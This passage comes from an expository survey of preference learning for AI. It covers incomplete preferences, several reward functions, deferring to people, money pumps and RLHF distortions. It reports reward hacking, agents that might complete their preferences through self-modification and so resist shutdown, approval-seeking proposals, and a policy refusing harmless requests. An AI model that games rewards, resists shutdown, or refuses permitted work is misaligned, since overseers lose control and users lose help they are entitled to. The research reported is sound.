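The theorem by Drago and colleagues also requires at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences between options' features, where k is the number of features. For 4,096 features, a common size for the final layer of a language model, that is about 8.4 million differences. Existing preference data sets fall far short of this condition, although it is sufficient rather than necessary.

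### What the ambiguity does to policies

A policy may be good even if the labels don't fully determine the rewards. A policy that maximises the total learned utility also maximises the true total. Other policies depend on how the developer weights the criteria, and for these policies the unknown strength of the conflict matters.

Developers have to choose γ, and Drago and colleagues advise choosing a value at least as high as the true one. If the chosen value is twice the true one, the learned functions show only half the true conflict. With two criteria, putting all the weight on the first learned function is then the same as putting 75% on the first true criterion and 25% on the second. The developer can therefore reach only policies that are best when each true criterion has between 25% and 75% of the weight. In the running example this rules nothing out, because A+ is best when the first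 criterion has more than 59% of the weight and C is best otherwise. If the chosen γ is too low, the learned functions exaggerate the conflict, and some weightings of them put a negative weight on a true criterion.

With three criteria, policies trained on weights fairly close to equal are still Pareto optimal for the true rewards, as long as γ isn't too low. More extreme weights can produce a policy that another policy beats on every criterion. But with the right γ, the theorem guarantees that no other policy is better on all three criteria by more than a quarter of the largest range any criterion has, even if all the weight is on one learned function. For four or more criteria, the paper gives a guarantee only for weights close to equal.

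A small simulation illustrates the difference between two and three criteria. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid for 20 steps, and a synthetic judge labelled 5,000 pairs of its paths. One criterion rewarded reaching a target in the bottom-right corner, and the other rewarded being near the top row. Averaged over ten runs, a learner given the correct γ recovered the target reward almost exactly. Its estimate of the other reward correctly decreased from top to bottom but differed from the true values by a constant.

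The researchers then added a third criterion, a penalty for standing next to obstacles. Part of this penalty appeared in the maps for the other two criteria, and the map for the top row also showed a reward at the target. An arbitrary rotation would produce this mixing. The synthetic judge followed the model exactly and had linear utilities, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but doesn't test whether people use the four labels this way.

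### How many criteria are there?

The theorems also assume that the developer knows the number of criteria. A developer who doesn't know it could look for the fewest criteria that reproduce the judge's answers. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) proves that this minimum equals the order dimension of her preferences, which is the smallest number of complete rankings that agree with one another on exactly the pairs she ranks. Finding the minimum is NP-hard, and even a rough approximation is computationally infeasible in the worst case.

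They suggest using the width instead, which is the size of the largest group of options that are all incomparable with one another. The width is easy to compute, unlike the minimum, and a set with that many functions is always enough. In the running example, A+, C and D are mutually incomparable, so the method would use three functions where two are enough. If a judge couldn't rank any pair among 100 replies, the method would use 100 functions, although two would reproduce her answers if one ranked the replies in the reverse order of the other.

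Even if two is the smallest number of functions that can reproduce a judge's preferences, the judge may have more than two criteria, because two functions can sometimes reproduce the preferences of someone with three. The method also treats every answer as accurate, so a single careless label could add a conflict that isn't there.

### Choosing from menus

Judges can also choose from several replies at once and keep every one they would accept. The information this adds depends on how they choose. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish a judge who keeps every undominated option from one who keeps only options that are best on at least one of her utilities.

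On a menu of A+, C and D, the first judge, who keeps undominated options, keeps all three. Her choices from pairs already determine what she will choose from any menu, so larger menus reduce the number of questions needed but add no information. The second judge drops D, which ranks in the middle on both criteria. Larger menus do add information about her, because if her utilities were the alternative pair of rankings, with D last on one and first on the other, she would make the same choices from pairs but would keep A+ and D and drop C from this menu.

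Benavoli and colleagues tested learning from menus with a simulated judge that had two utilities over options numbered from 1 to 9, including fractions. Offered options 2.8 and 6.8, the judge kept only 6.8, which scored higher on both utilities (9.47 and 3.05, against 7.25 and 1.79). Offered 5.2 and 6.8, it kept both, because 5.2 scored lower on the first utility (9.10) but higher on the second (8.88). They fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here assumes nearby options have similar utilities, to 100 such choices among 60 options.

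The judge made no errors, and the researchers specified that she had two utilities. The method recovered both, but only up to an increasing transformation, which preserves each utility's ranking of the options but not the spacing between them. Because the spacing is unknown, the developer can't tell from choices like these whether she would prefer D to a policy that sends A+ half the time and C the other half. To find out, the developer would have to include such mixtures on the menu.

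## How a system acts when options are left unranked

A system has to send one reply, so defenders of a single score conclude that it must first reduce any interval or set of values to one number per reply. In the running example, several rules can turn the two groups' scores into a choice, and the rules differ in which replies they allow.

| Rule | Replies it allows |
|---|---|
| Highest average, with equal weights | C |
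| Best worst case (the lower of the two scores is as high as possible) | D |
| Best for at least one group | A+, C |
| Undominated | A+, C, D |

Benavoli and colleagues note that when the options are gambles, "best for at least one function" is called E-admissibility and "undominated" is called maximality. Both rules remove A and B but leave the final choice open, which isn't in itself a failure of reason. *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) argues that the small-improvement test need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice.

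The two rules can leave very different numbers of replies. With ten independent reward functions, about 119 of 128 candidates are undominated, but at most ten can be best under one of the functions, unless there are ties.

### What a weighted average can't choose

If group 1 has weight w, then A+ has a weighted average of 2.5 + 6w and C has 9 − 5w, while D always has 5. The higher of the A+ and C scores is lowest when they tie, at a weight of about 59%. Both then score about 6.05, which is still a full point above D, so D never has the highest weighted average, although no other reply dominates it. If both groups scored D at 6.1, it would have the highest weighted average, but only for weights between 58% and 60%.

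A reward model can still rank D first using a single score that isn't a weighted average, such as the lower of the two groups' scores. Defenders of single scores are right that a system can act on one number, but the developer needs each group's score separately to compute it.

The worst-case rule also gives different results when applied to single replies and to policies. If the developer trains the policy to maximise the lower of the two groups' scores for each reply, the policy always sends D. If the developer instead maximises the average score of whichever group does worse, the best policy sends A+ 45% of the time and C 55%. Both groups then average about 6.05, the same value as at the tie, which follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem. Averages make sense for a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times, but D may be the better compromise for a leaflet that both groups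 will read once.

The worst-case rule's choice depends on where each group's scale starts. If we add 3 to all of group 2's scores, the rule picks A+, whose lower score is now 5.5, over D, whose lower score is still 5. Comparisons don't reveal where each scale starts, so a developer can't apply the rule using comparisons alone.

Minimising the largest regret avoids this problem. A reply's regret for a group is how far its score falls below that of the group's favourite reply. The largest regret across the groups is 4 for D, 4.5 for C and 6.5 for A+, and adding a constant to one group's scores does not change these numbers. The system therefore picks D on either scale, although the comparison is still valid only if a point means the same in both groups.

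Minimizing the largest regret has a different weakness, because the choice depends on which other options are available. If only A+ and D are available, their largest regrets are 2.5 and 3.5, so the system picks A+. If it then compares A+ with C, it picks C. But when all three are available at once, it picks D. A rule is path independent if narrowing down part of a menu first doesn't change the final choice. Benavoli and colleagues treat this as a minimal requirement of rationality. All four rules in the table meet it, which is useful for a system that filters 128 candidates in batches.

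### Showing, asking and sampling

A system doesn't have to settle every conflict itself. It can show several replies, let the user choose, or draw a policy at random. Halpern and colleagues also suggest merging the replies into one consensus answer.

Suppose group 1 makes up 55% of users. If the system draws each group's favourite in proportion to the group's size, it sends A+ 55% of the time and C 45%. Group 1 then gets an average utility of 6.48 and group 2 gets 5.43, so both do better than with D. The average over all users is 6.00, slightly below the 6.25 they would get if the system always sent C, but each group sometimes gets its favourite.

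Asking users which group's taste they share does much better in this example. If every user answers, group 1 gets A+ and group 2 gets C, for an average of 8.73. A system that uses a score to pick the same reply for everyone cannot match this. The gain is the best practical argument for keeping the groups' functions separate until the system acts, but it depends on users knowing what they want and not minding the question. It also disappears when both groups must read the same reply, or when one user is torn between two criteria.

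Showing A+ and C side by side avoids choosing between them but makes the user read more. A consensus answer is shorter, but it might be like D, which is neither group's favourite.

### Deferring to a person

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the game described earlier, known as the assistance game, in which a system can act, do nothing or defer to a person who can switch it off. Acting means replacing the status quo with a new option. The system aims only to maximise the person's utility.

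Benavoli and colleagues derive the expected value of each action. Write m for the system's estimate of how much better the new option is, s for the standard deviation of its uncertainty about that lead, and e for the standard deviation of the person's errors when she compares the two options. Measured from the status quo, doing nothing is worth 0, acting is worth m, and deferring is worth

m × Φ(m/T) + (s²/T) × φ(m/T), where T = √(s² + e²).

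Φ is the same normal-distribution function as before, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at the given value. With m = 1, acting is worth 1, and deferring is worth the following:

| System's uncertainty | Person makes no errors (e = 0) | Person makes errors (e = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| s = 1 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| s = 2 | 1.40 | 1.17 |

If the person makes no errors, deferring to her is always optimal, because she picks the better option, while the system can only pick the one that looks better on average. If the system is also certain about her utility, acting on the better option itself is equally good. If the system is certain but she makes errors, deferring is never optimal, since her mistakes can only make the outcome worse. If the system is uncertain and she makes errors, whether deferring is optimal depends on which does more harm, its uncertainty or her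 errors.

Penalising questions also makes a system less likely to defer. With a penalty of 0.1 points, a system with s = 1 no longer defers even to a person who makes no errors, because deferring is now worth 0.98. A system with no uncertainty never defers if there is any penalty for asking. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to stay in control shouldn't penalise a system for sending them questions.

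A test of the theory used 1,000 simulations. In each, a simulated person with a randomly drawn utility function gave 30 noisy preferences, which the system used to estimate her utility and choose an action. A system with only a point estimate, like the output of an ordinary neural network, never deferred. Three methods that tracked uncertainty did defer, with fairly small differences between them.

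The zero for the point estimate follows from the set-up. A system that treats its estimate as exact has s = 0, and the simulated person made errors, so the formula rules out deferring. The simulations support intervals over single scores only if the system decides for itself when to ask. A developer could instead give a single-score system a fixed rule, such as asking whenever the two best options are within a point of each other.

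What the system proposes also matters. Benavoli and colleagues compare a system that proposes whatever is best for the person with one that proposes whatever she is most likely to approve. Suppose she weights the two criteria equally and the status quo is A. If she makes no errors, she would approve either A+ or C, so a system that seeks only approval has no reason to prefer C, although C is one point better. They call the approval-seeking strategy "corporate" because small improvements lead to many more exchanges, which benefits companies that charge by use.

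With several utilities, each action has one value per utility, and the system can compare actions only by dominance. In this version, the person approves the new option only if it is better on every utility, and otherwise keeps the status quo. If she makes no errors, no other action dominates deferring, whether or not the system is certain about her utilities. If she makes errors and the system is certain, either acting or doing nothing dominates deferring, at least when the new option or the status quo is better on every utility.

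"Undominated" is a weaker guarantee than "optimal". Suppose the two columns of the running example are one judge's criteria, A is the status quo and the system proposes B. If the system asks the judge, she keeps A, because B is worse on the first criterion. Asking therefore gives (8, 2), and sending B without asking gives (3, 7). Neither dominates, so the system has no reason under the theorem to ask before it sends B. Benavoli and colleagues have the system take no action when it can't rank its options. That is sensible, but it doesn't follow from dominance, so the developer has to add it as a separate rule.

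If a judge is torn between two options but has to pick one, her choices can make her look error-prone. A system that is certain about her utility then has a reason not to ask her. Letting her call the options incomparable removes that reason.

All of these guarantees assume that the person and the system hold the same beliefs about the world. Garber and colleagues raised the problem of differing beliefs. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that it weakens the guarantees and leave it to future work.

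### Swaps that end in a loss

Leaving options unranked can also cause problems when a system makes a series of decisions. Suppose a writing assistant has draft A+ and can replace it with B. The two groups disagree about which is better, so the assistant may make the swap. It can then replace B with A, and may do so for the same reason. It now has A, which both groups like less than A+. An assistant that flips a coin over every unranked swap will end up with A a quarter of the time.

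This is a version of a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defines a money-pump argument as one in which an otherwise rational agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face. Gustafsson uses such cases to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness.

The classic example of an exploitable agent is one with cyclic preferences. Condorcet's three judges prefer x to y, y to z and z to x by majority vote. A system that follows those majorities and holds x will swap it for z, then z for y, and then pay a small fee to get x back. Its preferences require every swap. The assistant with unranked drafts is in a better position because it could have refused either of its swaps without going against any preference.

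*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) shows that, at least when outcomes are certain, an agent's preferences can't force it into a loss if they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. This holds even if the agent never looks ahead. A system that ranks options by unanimity among its reward functions meets this condition, but one that ranks them by majority vote may not.

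An agent needs an extra rule to avoid losses that its preferences permit but don't require. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans and avoids any plan that is worse than another it could have chosen earlier. The assistant has three plans: keep A+, swap to B and stop, or swap to B and then to A. Since A+ is better than A, the rule excludes swapping twice and allows the other two plans. An assistant that has moved to B will then refuse A, although it can't rank A against B. The rule never makes the agent take an option it considers worse, because the rule only settles choices that the agent's preferences leave open.

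Petersen proves that the rule prevents permitted losses for agents that replan at every step and for agents that reason backwards from their last decision. Under uncertainty, only the first proof needs to assume that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

Gustafsson's argument for completeness appeals to caution. If a later choice could leave an agent worse off, and reaching it can't make the agent better off, the agent should avoid reaching it. An agent that followed this principle might pay a little to avoid the swaps, even though it could have kept what it had for free. The principle seems too strong for an agent that can rely on itself to refuse the second swap. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that the conclusions of money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, depend on substantive assumptions about how agents behave, and that a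 crucial one is probably false.

To avoid the loss, the agent must let its choices depend on its history. For example, two assistants with the same reward functions might both hold draft B, but the one that started with A+ must refuse A, while the one that started with B may accept it. A developer who sees only the current draft and the current offer can't predict which will accept. The assistant also needs a record of what it has turned down, which a reward model that scores one finished reply at a time doesn't provide. Defenders of completeness can fairly object that the available drafts are the same in both cases, so a past offer shouldn't matter.

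As the record of refusals grows, the agent might start to behave as though it could rank everything. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows its possible choices in advance. A mule that can't rank hay and water becomes predictable once it starts walking towards the water, but it could equally have set off for the hay. If the agent meets choices it had never considered, its preferences can become more complete, but only if new options appear, and never fully complete. This answer works better for describing preferences than for controlling behaviour, because a developer who wants a system to stay neutral between two outcomes gains little from its having been neutral before it picked one.

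That concern arose in work on AI systems that people can shut down. Elliott Thornley proposed building agents with gaps in their preferences so that they would not resist shutdown, and critics replied that agents might close the gaps themselves. *Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and Lorell, argues that such agents will tend to complete their preferences by committing themselves in advance or modifying themselves. The argument treats the agent as a group of subagents that can sign contracts with one another.

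The running example shows why a contract could be attractive. Suppose the system must answer two prompts, the five candidate replies have the same scores each time, and D is the default. If every change needs both groups' approval, the system sends D twice, because group 2 objects to A+ and group 1 objects to C. Sending A+ for one prompt and C for the other would raise both groups' totals, group 1's from 10 to 12.5 and group 2's from 10 to 11.5.

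A system that compares whole plans can capture this gain without a contract, because sending A+ once and C once dominates sending D twice. It doesn't have to complete its preferences, since sending A+ twice and sending C twice are also undominated. But the undominated plans are closer to what a system using a weighted average would choose. However many prompts there are, an undominated plan sends D at most once, because replacing any two Ds with one A+ and one C is better for both groups. The more often a system acts, and the more its developers care about totals, the less it loses by using a weighted average.

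### Recognising a hard choice and resolving it

All these responses require the system to detect when a choice is hard. Kangyu Wang calls this the Identification Problem. As we saw, neither a weighted sum nor a list of undominated options solves it. Wang also rejects the popular shortcut of measuring how evenly a system spreads its probability over the options. An even spread can mean that the options are incomparable, but it can also mean that they are equally good or that the system lacks information.

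A language model could learn to label choices that people find hard, but Wang doubts this would work in practice. Ordinary behaviour rarely shows whether someone was torn, indifferent or unsure, and most people don't use a word like "incommensurable" precisely enough to label their own choices. Relying on a few trained experts would make the labels less representative. The worry is reasonable when people are asked for the label directly, but the small-improvement test probes the same distinction with ordinary questions about which reply is better.

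Wang suggests using a group of reward models that must agree. This would identify hard choices, but it could be slower and more expensive. It also differs from the usual way of handling uncertain weights, which assumes that one set of weights is correct. In a hard choice, there may be no correct weights to find, even for someone who knows everything relevant.

A system that recognises that a choice is hard still faces the Resolution Problem. Wang uses "resolving" a choice to mean coming to prefer one option through deliberation, rather than just selecting one. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to decide between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Tossing a coin would have given the student an answer but not a preference. Wang argues that people can rethink their priorities in such cases, whereas no known technology lets an AI system change its objectives in the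 same way. Some systems adjust their own reward models, but only within a framework that people designed for human purposes.

A judge with a set of reward functions can resolve an unranked choice by narrowing the set. The judge who gives the first criterion between 40% and 60% of the weight can't rank A+ and C, because C wins by 7 to 4.9 at 40% and A+ wins by 6.1 to 6 at 60%. If she thinks it over and decides that the first criterion deserves at most 58%, C wins at every remaining weight. A computer could do the same arithmetic, but it would need a reason to remove some weights and not others, and permission to do so.

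Wang considers three ways to handle a choice that the system has recognised as hard:

- **Hand it to a person.** This keeps value judgments with people, but a self-driving car that returned control at every hard choice would be useless and dangerous.
- **Pick arbitrarily.** A random draw is quick and cheap, and it seems fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. It seems wrong for a choice like the student's.
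- **Let the system resolve it.** The system would have to revise its own objectives, which could lead it away from what people want and make its decisions harder to explain.

For low-stakes replies, a random draw or a short list is probably enough, and developers can reserve deferral for important choices that can wait for a person to decide. The case for letting a system resolve hard choices itself is much weaker. Wang suggests that doing so might matter for accountability, since a random draw breaks the link between a system's internal states and its actions. But this supports building such systems only if an AI system can be accountable for its choices, which Wang notes most philosophers seem to doubt.

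## What training on each kind of reward has produced

Besides ranking replies, a reward model is used in RLHF to train a policy. This training can change how much of the disagreement in people's preferences is reflected in the replies that users see.

### From a majority to near-certainty

Standard RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting policy),

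where β sets the strength of the drift penalty. Suppose a share p of people prefer reply x to reply y, and the Bradley-Terry scores fit that share exactly. The best policy then produces the two replies in the ratio

odds of x against y = (odds under the starting policy) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the population's odds to the 10th power or higher. If 80% of people prefer x and the starting policy is neutral, β = 0.1 gives odds of 4^10, or about a million to one, so the policy produces x 99.9999% of the time.

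The effect is milder in the running example, where group 1 makes up 55% of the judges and the fitted scores for A+ and C are 0.55 and 0.29. Starting from equal probabilities, a policy with β = 0.1 would send A+ 93% of the time and C 7%. With β = 0.01, it would almost never send C.

The starting policy causes a second distortion, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) study in detail in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Suppose β is 1, so the exponent has no effect, but the starting policy writes C nine times as often as A+. Training on this pair alone would then produce A+ 12% of the time, although 55% of judges prefer it. This distortion can favour a majority or a minority, depending on what the model tended to write before training.

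In extreme cases the policy almost completely ignores one side, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. They sampled two replies per prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the starting model often gave one reply a much higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Differences in length may explain the gap in probability, because each extra word multiplies a reply's probability by another number below one.

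Collapse can happen even with a good reward model. The formula assumes that the scores predict people's choices perfectly, so the problem lies in how the policy uses the scores. The formula describes the end point of training, and Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the bias, though it can't remove it entirely.

One remedy replaces the drift penalty with a bonus of −log π(y), which is larger for replies that the policy rarely produces. The best policy then produces each reply with probability proportional to exp(r(y)), as the reward model's predictions imply. The bonus would also encourage meaningless text, so the method applies it only to replies that are reasonably likely under the starting model.

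Experiments testing this used a public version of HH-RLHF with 112,000 training examples and measured how far the policy's relative probabilities for two replies diverged from the reward model's. With β = 1, the divergence fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. However, a closer match didn't always mean more variety. With β = 0.1, the version that matched best on Llama-2-7B had slightly lower entropy than standard RLHF (0.90 against 0.92), and its replies were about twice as long.

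Slocum and colleagues instead split the drift penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety with strength α and one that keeps the policy close to its starting point with strength β. Training then raises the population's odds to the power 1/α, so each reply gets its proportional share when α = 1, again assuming a neutral starting policy.

After fine-tuning on HH-RLHF, Mistral-7B generated 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. With ordinary preference training (DPO), the stories often reused the same name and family relationship. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes each word choice more random, made the stories more varied but also produced many strings that weren't words. Setting α to twice β increased variety with much less damage to the text. Even with this setting, the model's replies are far from proportional to people's preferences. If β were 0.1, for example,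 an 80% majority would get its preferred reply 99.9% of the time.

Slocum and colleagues found that the method worked best at settings between standard training and full proportionality. They suspect that noisy labels are one reason, since favouring the majority also filters out random mistakes. Another possible reason is that, in the running example, a policy that followed the fitted Bradley-Terry scores proportionally would send A 14% of the time and B 11%, although everyone prefers A+ to A and C to B. Sending each group's favourite in proportion to the group's size, as described earlier, avoids both A and B but requires separate functions.

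### Penalising uncertain rewards

Training on a single score can also lead to reward hacking, in which a policy's rewards keep rising while its answers get worse. Supporters of intervals hope to prevent this by lowering the reward where the reward model's estimate is uncertain.

In early work from 2023, teams led by Thomas Coste and Jacob Eisenstein studied whether ensembles, which combine several reward models, could reduce reward hacking. A cautious developer can use the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the scores' variance from their average. The title of Eisenstein and colleagues' paper states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

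Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train one model, PURM, to return a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each reply, as the mean-and-variance version of DPL does. To predict a choice, PURM averages the Bradley-Terry formula over both normal distributions:

P(x preferred to y) = average of σ(z), where z is normal with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance s(x)² + s(y)².

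Wider distributions pull predictions towards 50%, so training tends to narrow them when the model predicts a comparison correctly and widen them when it predicts wrongly, and contradictory labels keep them wide.

PURM doesn't use the standard deviation directly as its measure of uncertainty. Instead, it calculates how much a reply's distribution overlaps with another's:

overlap(x, y) = √(2 s(x) s(y) / (s(x)² + s(y)²)) × exp(−(μ(x) − μ(y))² / (4 (s(x)² + s(y)²))).

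The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that are far apart. A reply's uncertainty u(x) is its average overlap with other recent replies, and the policy trains on

penalised reward = μ(x) − λ × u(x).

Sun and colleagues built the reward model on Llama-3.1-8B and trained a Qwen2.5-3B policy on HH-RLHF prompts with λ = 10. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's, and the untrained policy won 14.6% of these comparisons.

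| Reward used in training | Steps until the highest win rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five-model ensemble, average | 896 | 47.0% |
| Five-model ensemble, lowest score | 896 | 50.3% |
| Five-model ensemble, average minus half the variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

PURM delayed the decline and improved the best policy, while the ensembles delayed the decline but barely improved the best policy. In two examples, the policy trained on a single score refused harmless requests that the PURM policy answered normally. The benefit depends on the penalty λ. Setting it to 0 gave roughly the single-score result, and setting it to 50 stopped the policy from learning a stable strategy. These results are stronger evidence for using a spread in training than the risk-averse test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ranked finished answers without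 training a policy.

PURM's penalty also lowers the reward for replies on which people merely disagree, because it doesn't distinguish real disagreement from careless labels or unfamiliar replies. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the model became confident in the opposite preference. The reversed labels stand in for inconsistent labelling, but two groups with opposite tastes would produce the same contradictions. PURM's uncertainty was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat.

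In the running example, suppose the groups are equal in size and PURM recovers the mean and spread of their scores exactly. Reply D has no spread, so its distribution doesn't overlap with any other and its uncertainty is 0. Reply C's distribution overlaps with the other four by about 0.72 on average. With λ = 10, D keeps its reward of 5 and C falls from 6.5 to −0.7. The policy would therefore learn to send D, which neither group likes best.

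Overlap is also an odd measure of uncertainty because it depends on the mean. Suppose every other reply has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new reply with the same distribution has an uncertainty of 1 and a penalised reward of −10. A new reply with a mean of −4 and the same standard deviation overlaps much less with the others, so its penalised reward is −5.4 and it ranks higher despite being worse. A wider range of means would reduce this effect. PURM still clearly worked better than the alternatives in Sun and colleagues' own test.

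Ensemble penalties should be gentler on disagreement. If a model estimates the lead of one reply over another from m comparisons of that pair, the standard error is about

1 / √(m × p × (1 − p)).

With 100 comparisons, this is 0.20 for an even split and 0.33 for a 90-10 split. Ensemble members trained on plenty of data should therefore all estimate a similarly small reward gap for a contested pair, so the penalty should be small. Consistent with this, the ensemble's spread did not track the share of reversed labels in Sun and colleagues' tests. But it also did not distinguish unfamiliar topics from familiar ones, as the penalty requires.

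That failure fits Gleave and Irving's 2022 finding that disagreement among ensemble members was only weakly linked to error. Adding members or using a larger model strengthened the link only modestly. Gleave and Irving had hoped that uncertainty estimates would support risk-averse training, which might avoid high-scoring gibberish while relying less on a drift penalty, but they did not train a policy this way.

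### Training for the worst-off group

A set of reward functions allows a developer to train for whichever group does worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first argue that a single reward can't align a policy with diverse preferences. They compare the policy trained on pooled comparisons with the best policy for group u, and value both by group u's own reward minus the drift penalty. The gap between the two satisfies

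gap ≥ K × ε × (1 − share of group u) / β²,

where K depends on the reward model's features and on how smoothly the policy responds to the reward. The bound grows as the group gets smaller. Reducing a group's share from 40% to 10% raises it by half.

The quantity ε measures how distinctive group u is. With two groups, it is the distance between their preferences. With more, it is the distance from u to some other group j, minus the largest distance from j to any remaining group. The theorem applies only if ε is positive, so u must be further from j than any other group is. A moderate group between two extremes might not be the furthest from either, and the theorem would then give it no bound.

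Much of the gap comes from having one policy, although Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF. If two groups have different ideal policies, any shared policy falls short of at least one of them, whether it was trained on one reward function or several. The theorem is therefore better evidence for offering several policies than for training one policy on several reward functions.

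The method learns each group's reward function by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which group each set of answers came from and refitting the functions. It then trains one policy to maximise the average reward of the group that does worst, minus the drift penalty.

Chakraborty and colleagues divided preferences over movie-review text into two groups to show how a single score fails. The majority wanted positive reviews of any length, while the minority wanted concise reviews and didn't care about sentiment. The policy trained on a single score wrote very positive text without making it concise. The researchers report that max-min training outperformed existing methods on both GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2.

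The two groups' preferences in the movie-review example conflict only mildly, because a review can easily be both positive and short. A single score that gave conciseness enough weight could probably satisfy both groups, so the failure shows the danger of letting group size set the weights. The example doesn't show what max-min training achieves when one group's gain is the other's loss, as with A+ and C.

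Training for the worst-off group can mean training for the majority. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) compares a newer method with MaxMin-RLHF on dialogue data. Its simulated majority gives 30% of the weight to helpfulness and 70% to harmlessness, and its minority cares only about helpfulness. The majority had the lower average reward in every experiment, so a max-min rule would mostly protect the majority. For a minority of 1%, the two methods had similar win rates, 34% for the newer method and 33% for MaxMin-RLHF.

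The lower reward may not mean the majority was less satisfied, because two separately trained reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and their scales may differ.

### Finding the functions without group labels

MaxMin-RLHF estimates which group gave each set of answers. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, avoid this by treating each comparison as a separate objective. Their method, Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), starts with a population of random reward functions and repeats these steps:

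1. Shuffle the comparisons.
2. Keep only the functions that rank the first pair correctly, then only those that also rank the second pair correctly, and so on. If no remaining function gets a pair right, keep them all and move on.
3. Add the survivor to the next population, and reshuffle to choose the next one.
4. Once the population is full, add small random changes to its members and start again.

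A shuffle that begins with "A+ over C" favours functions like group 1's, and one that begins with "C over A+" favours functions like group 2's. The method can therefore retain conflicting functions without knowing who made each comparison.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that each group's best policy is Pareto optimal for the pooled comparisons if the labels contain no noise. But Pareto-optimal functions don't necessarily belong to any group. For example, a shuffle that begins with "A+ over C" and "B over A" could select a function that agrees with group 1 on the first pair and group 2 on the second. Wrong labels are also a problem, because each one becomes an objective, and a function may survive selection by satisfying it.

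The team also used POPL to train policies directly in two simulated tasks. In a grid world, one group wanted the agent to reach its goal through the top door and the other through the bottom door. POPL found a policy for each group, while the comparison method's policies all served the same group. In a robotics benchmark, where one group valued speed and the other slow, safe movement, POPL produced better policies for each group and a better compromise.

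They also reran the jailbreak test from Siththaranjan and colleagues, using the combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels. This comes closest to comparing all three outputs on the same data.

| Output | How it ranks answers | Preferred the jailbroken answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution (categorical) | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
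| Distribution (categorical) | Low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| Set of functions (POPL) | Mean | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| Set of functions (POPL) | Low end | 15.0% | 65.7% |

POPL was the safest method when the researchers averaged its functions into a single score. Learning several functions and then combining them can therefore be better than learning one from the pooled data. Using a low percentile instead of the average helped the distribution more than POPL's set, and put the distribution slightly ahead. That lead was about three of the 187 pairs, and POPL used the 10th percentile where Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1st. The test measured how reward models rank answers, and the researchers did not train a language model on any of the rewards.

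Adding POPL to an existing reward model takes little compute because it changes only the last layer. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model in under an hour on one graphics processor. They acknowledge that its reliance on random changes instead of gradients is a limitation.

### Several policies instead of one

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a separate policy for each of six preferences, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Tulu model, and merged the ones a user asked for. The preferences came in three pairs: simple or expert, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. Choosing one from each pair gives eight possible combinations. GPT-4 simulated the annotators who compared replies.

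To serve a user, the system takes a weighted average of the three relevant policies' parameters, with no further training. Developers therefore train one policy for each preference rather than one for each combination of preferences. With ten pairs of preferences, they would train 20 policies to cover 1,024 kinds of user.

Jang and colleagues compared the methods on 50 prompts for each of the eight users. For each of the user's three preferences, a reply gained a point if it won and lost a point if it lost. The table gives average win rates against the other five methods tested, ignoring ties.

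| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Crowdworkers as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Preferences stated in the prompt, no extra training | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| One policy trained on all eight combinations | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Merged policies | 55.2% | 55.3% |

Merged policies ranked first when GPT-4 was the judge and second when crowdworkers were, behind the policy trained on every combination. Unlike ordinary RLHF, both methods were given the user's preferences, which gave them an advantage. But crowdworkers also preferred merged policies to prompting with the same preferences, by 62.5% to 37.5%, so training on separate rewards did help.

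The experiment never merged policies trained on opposite preferences, such as concise and thorough, so we can't tell what would come from merging a policy that sends reply A+ with one that sends reply C. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks doesn't average their output probabilities, so the result might be a mixture of the two replies, a compromise or something worse.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns one reward function from each teacher and trains six policies together that weight the teachers differently. The policies share experience, and the system updates the reward functions as new comparisons arrive. Each user then picks the policy they like best.

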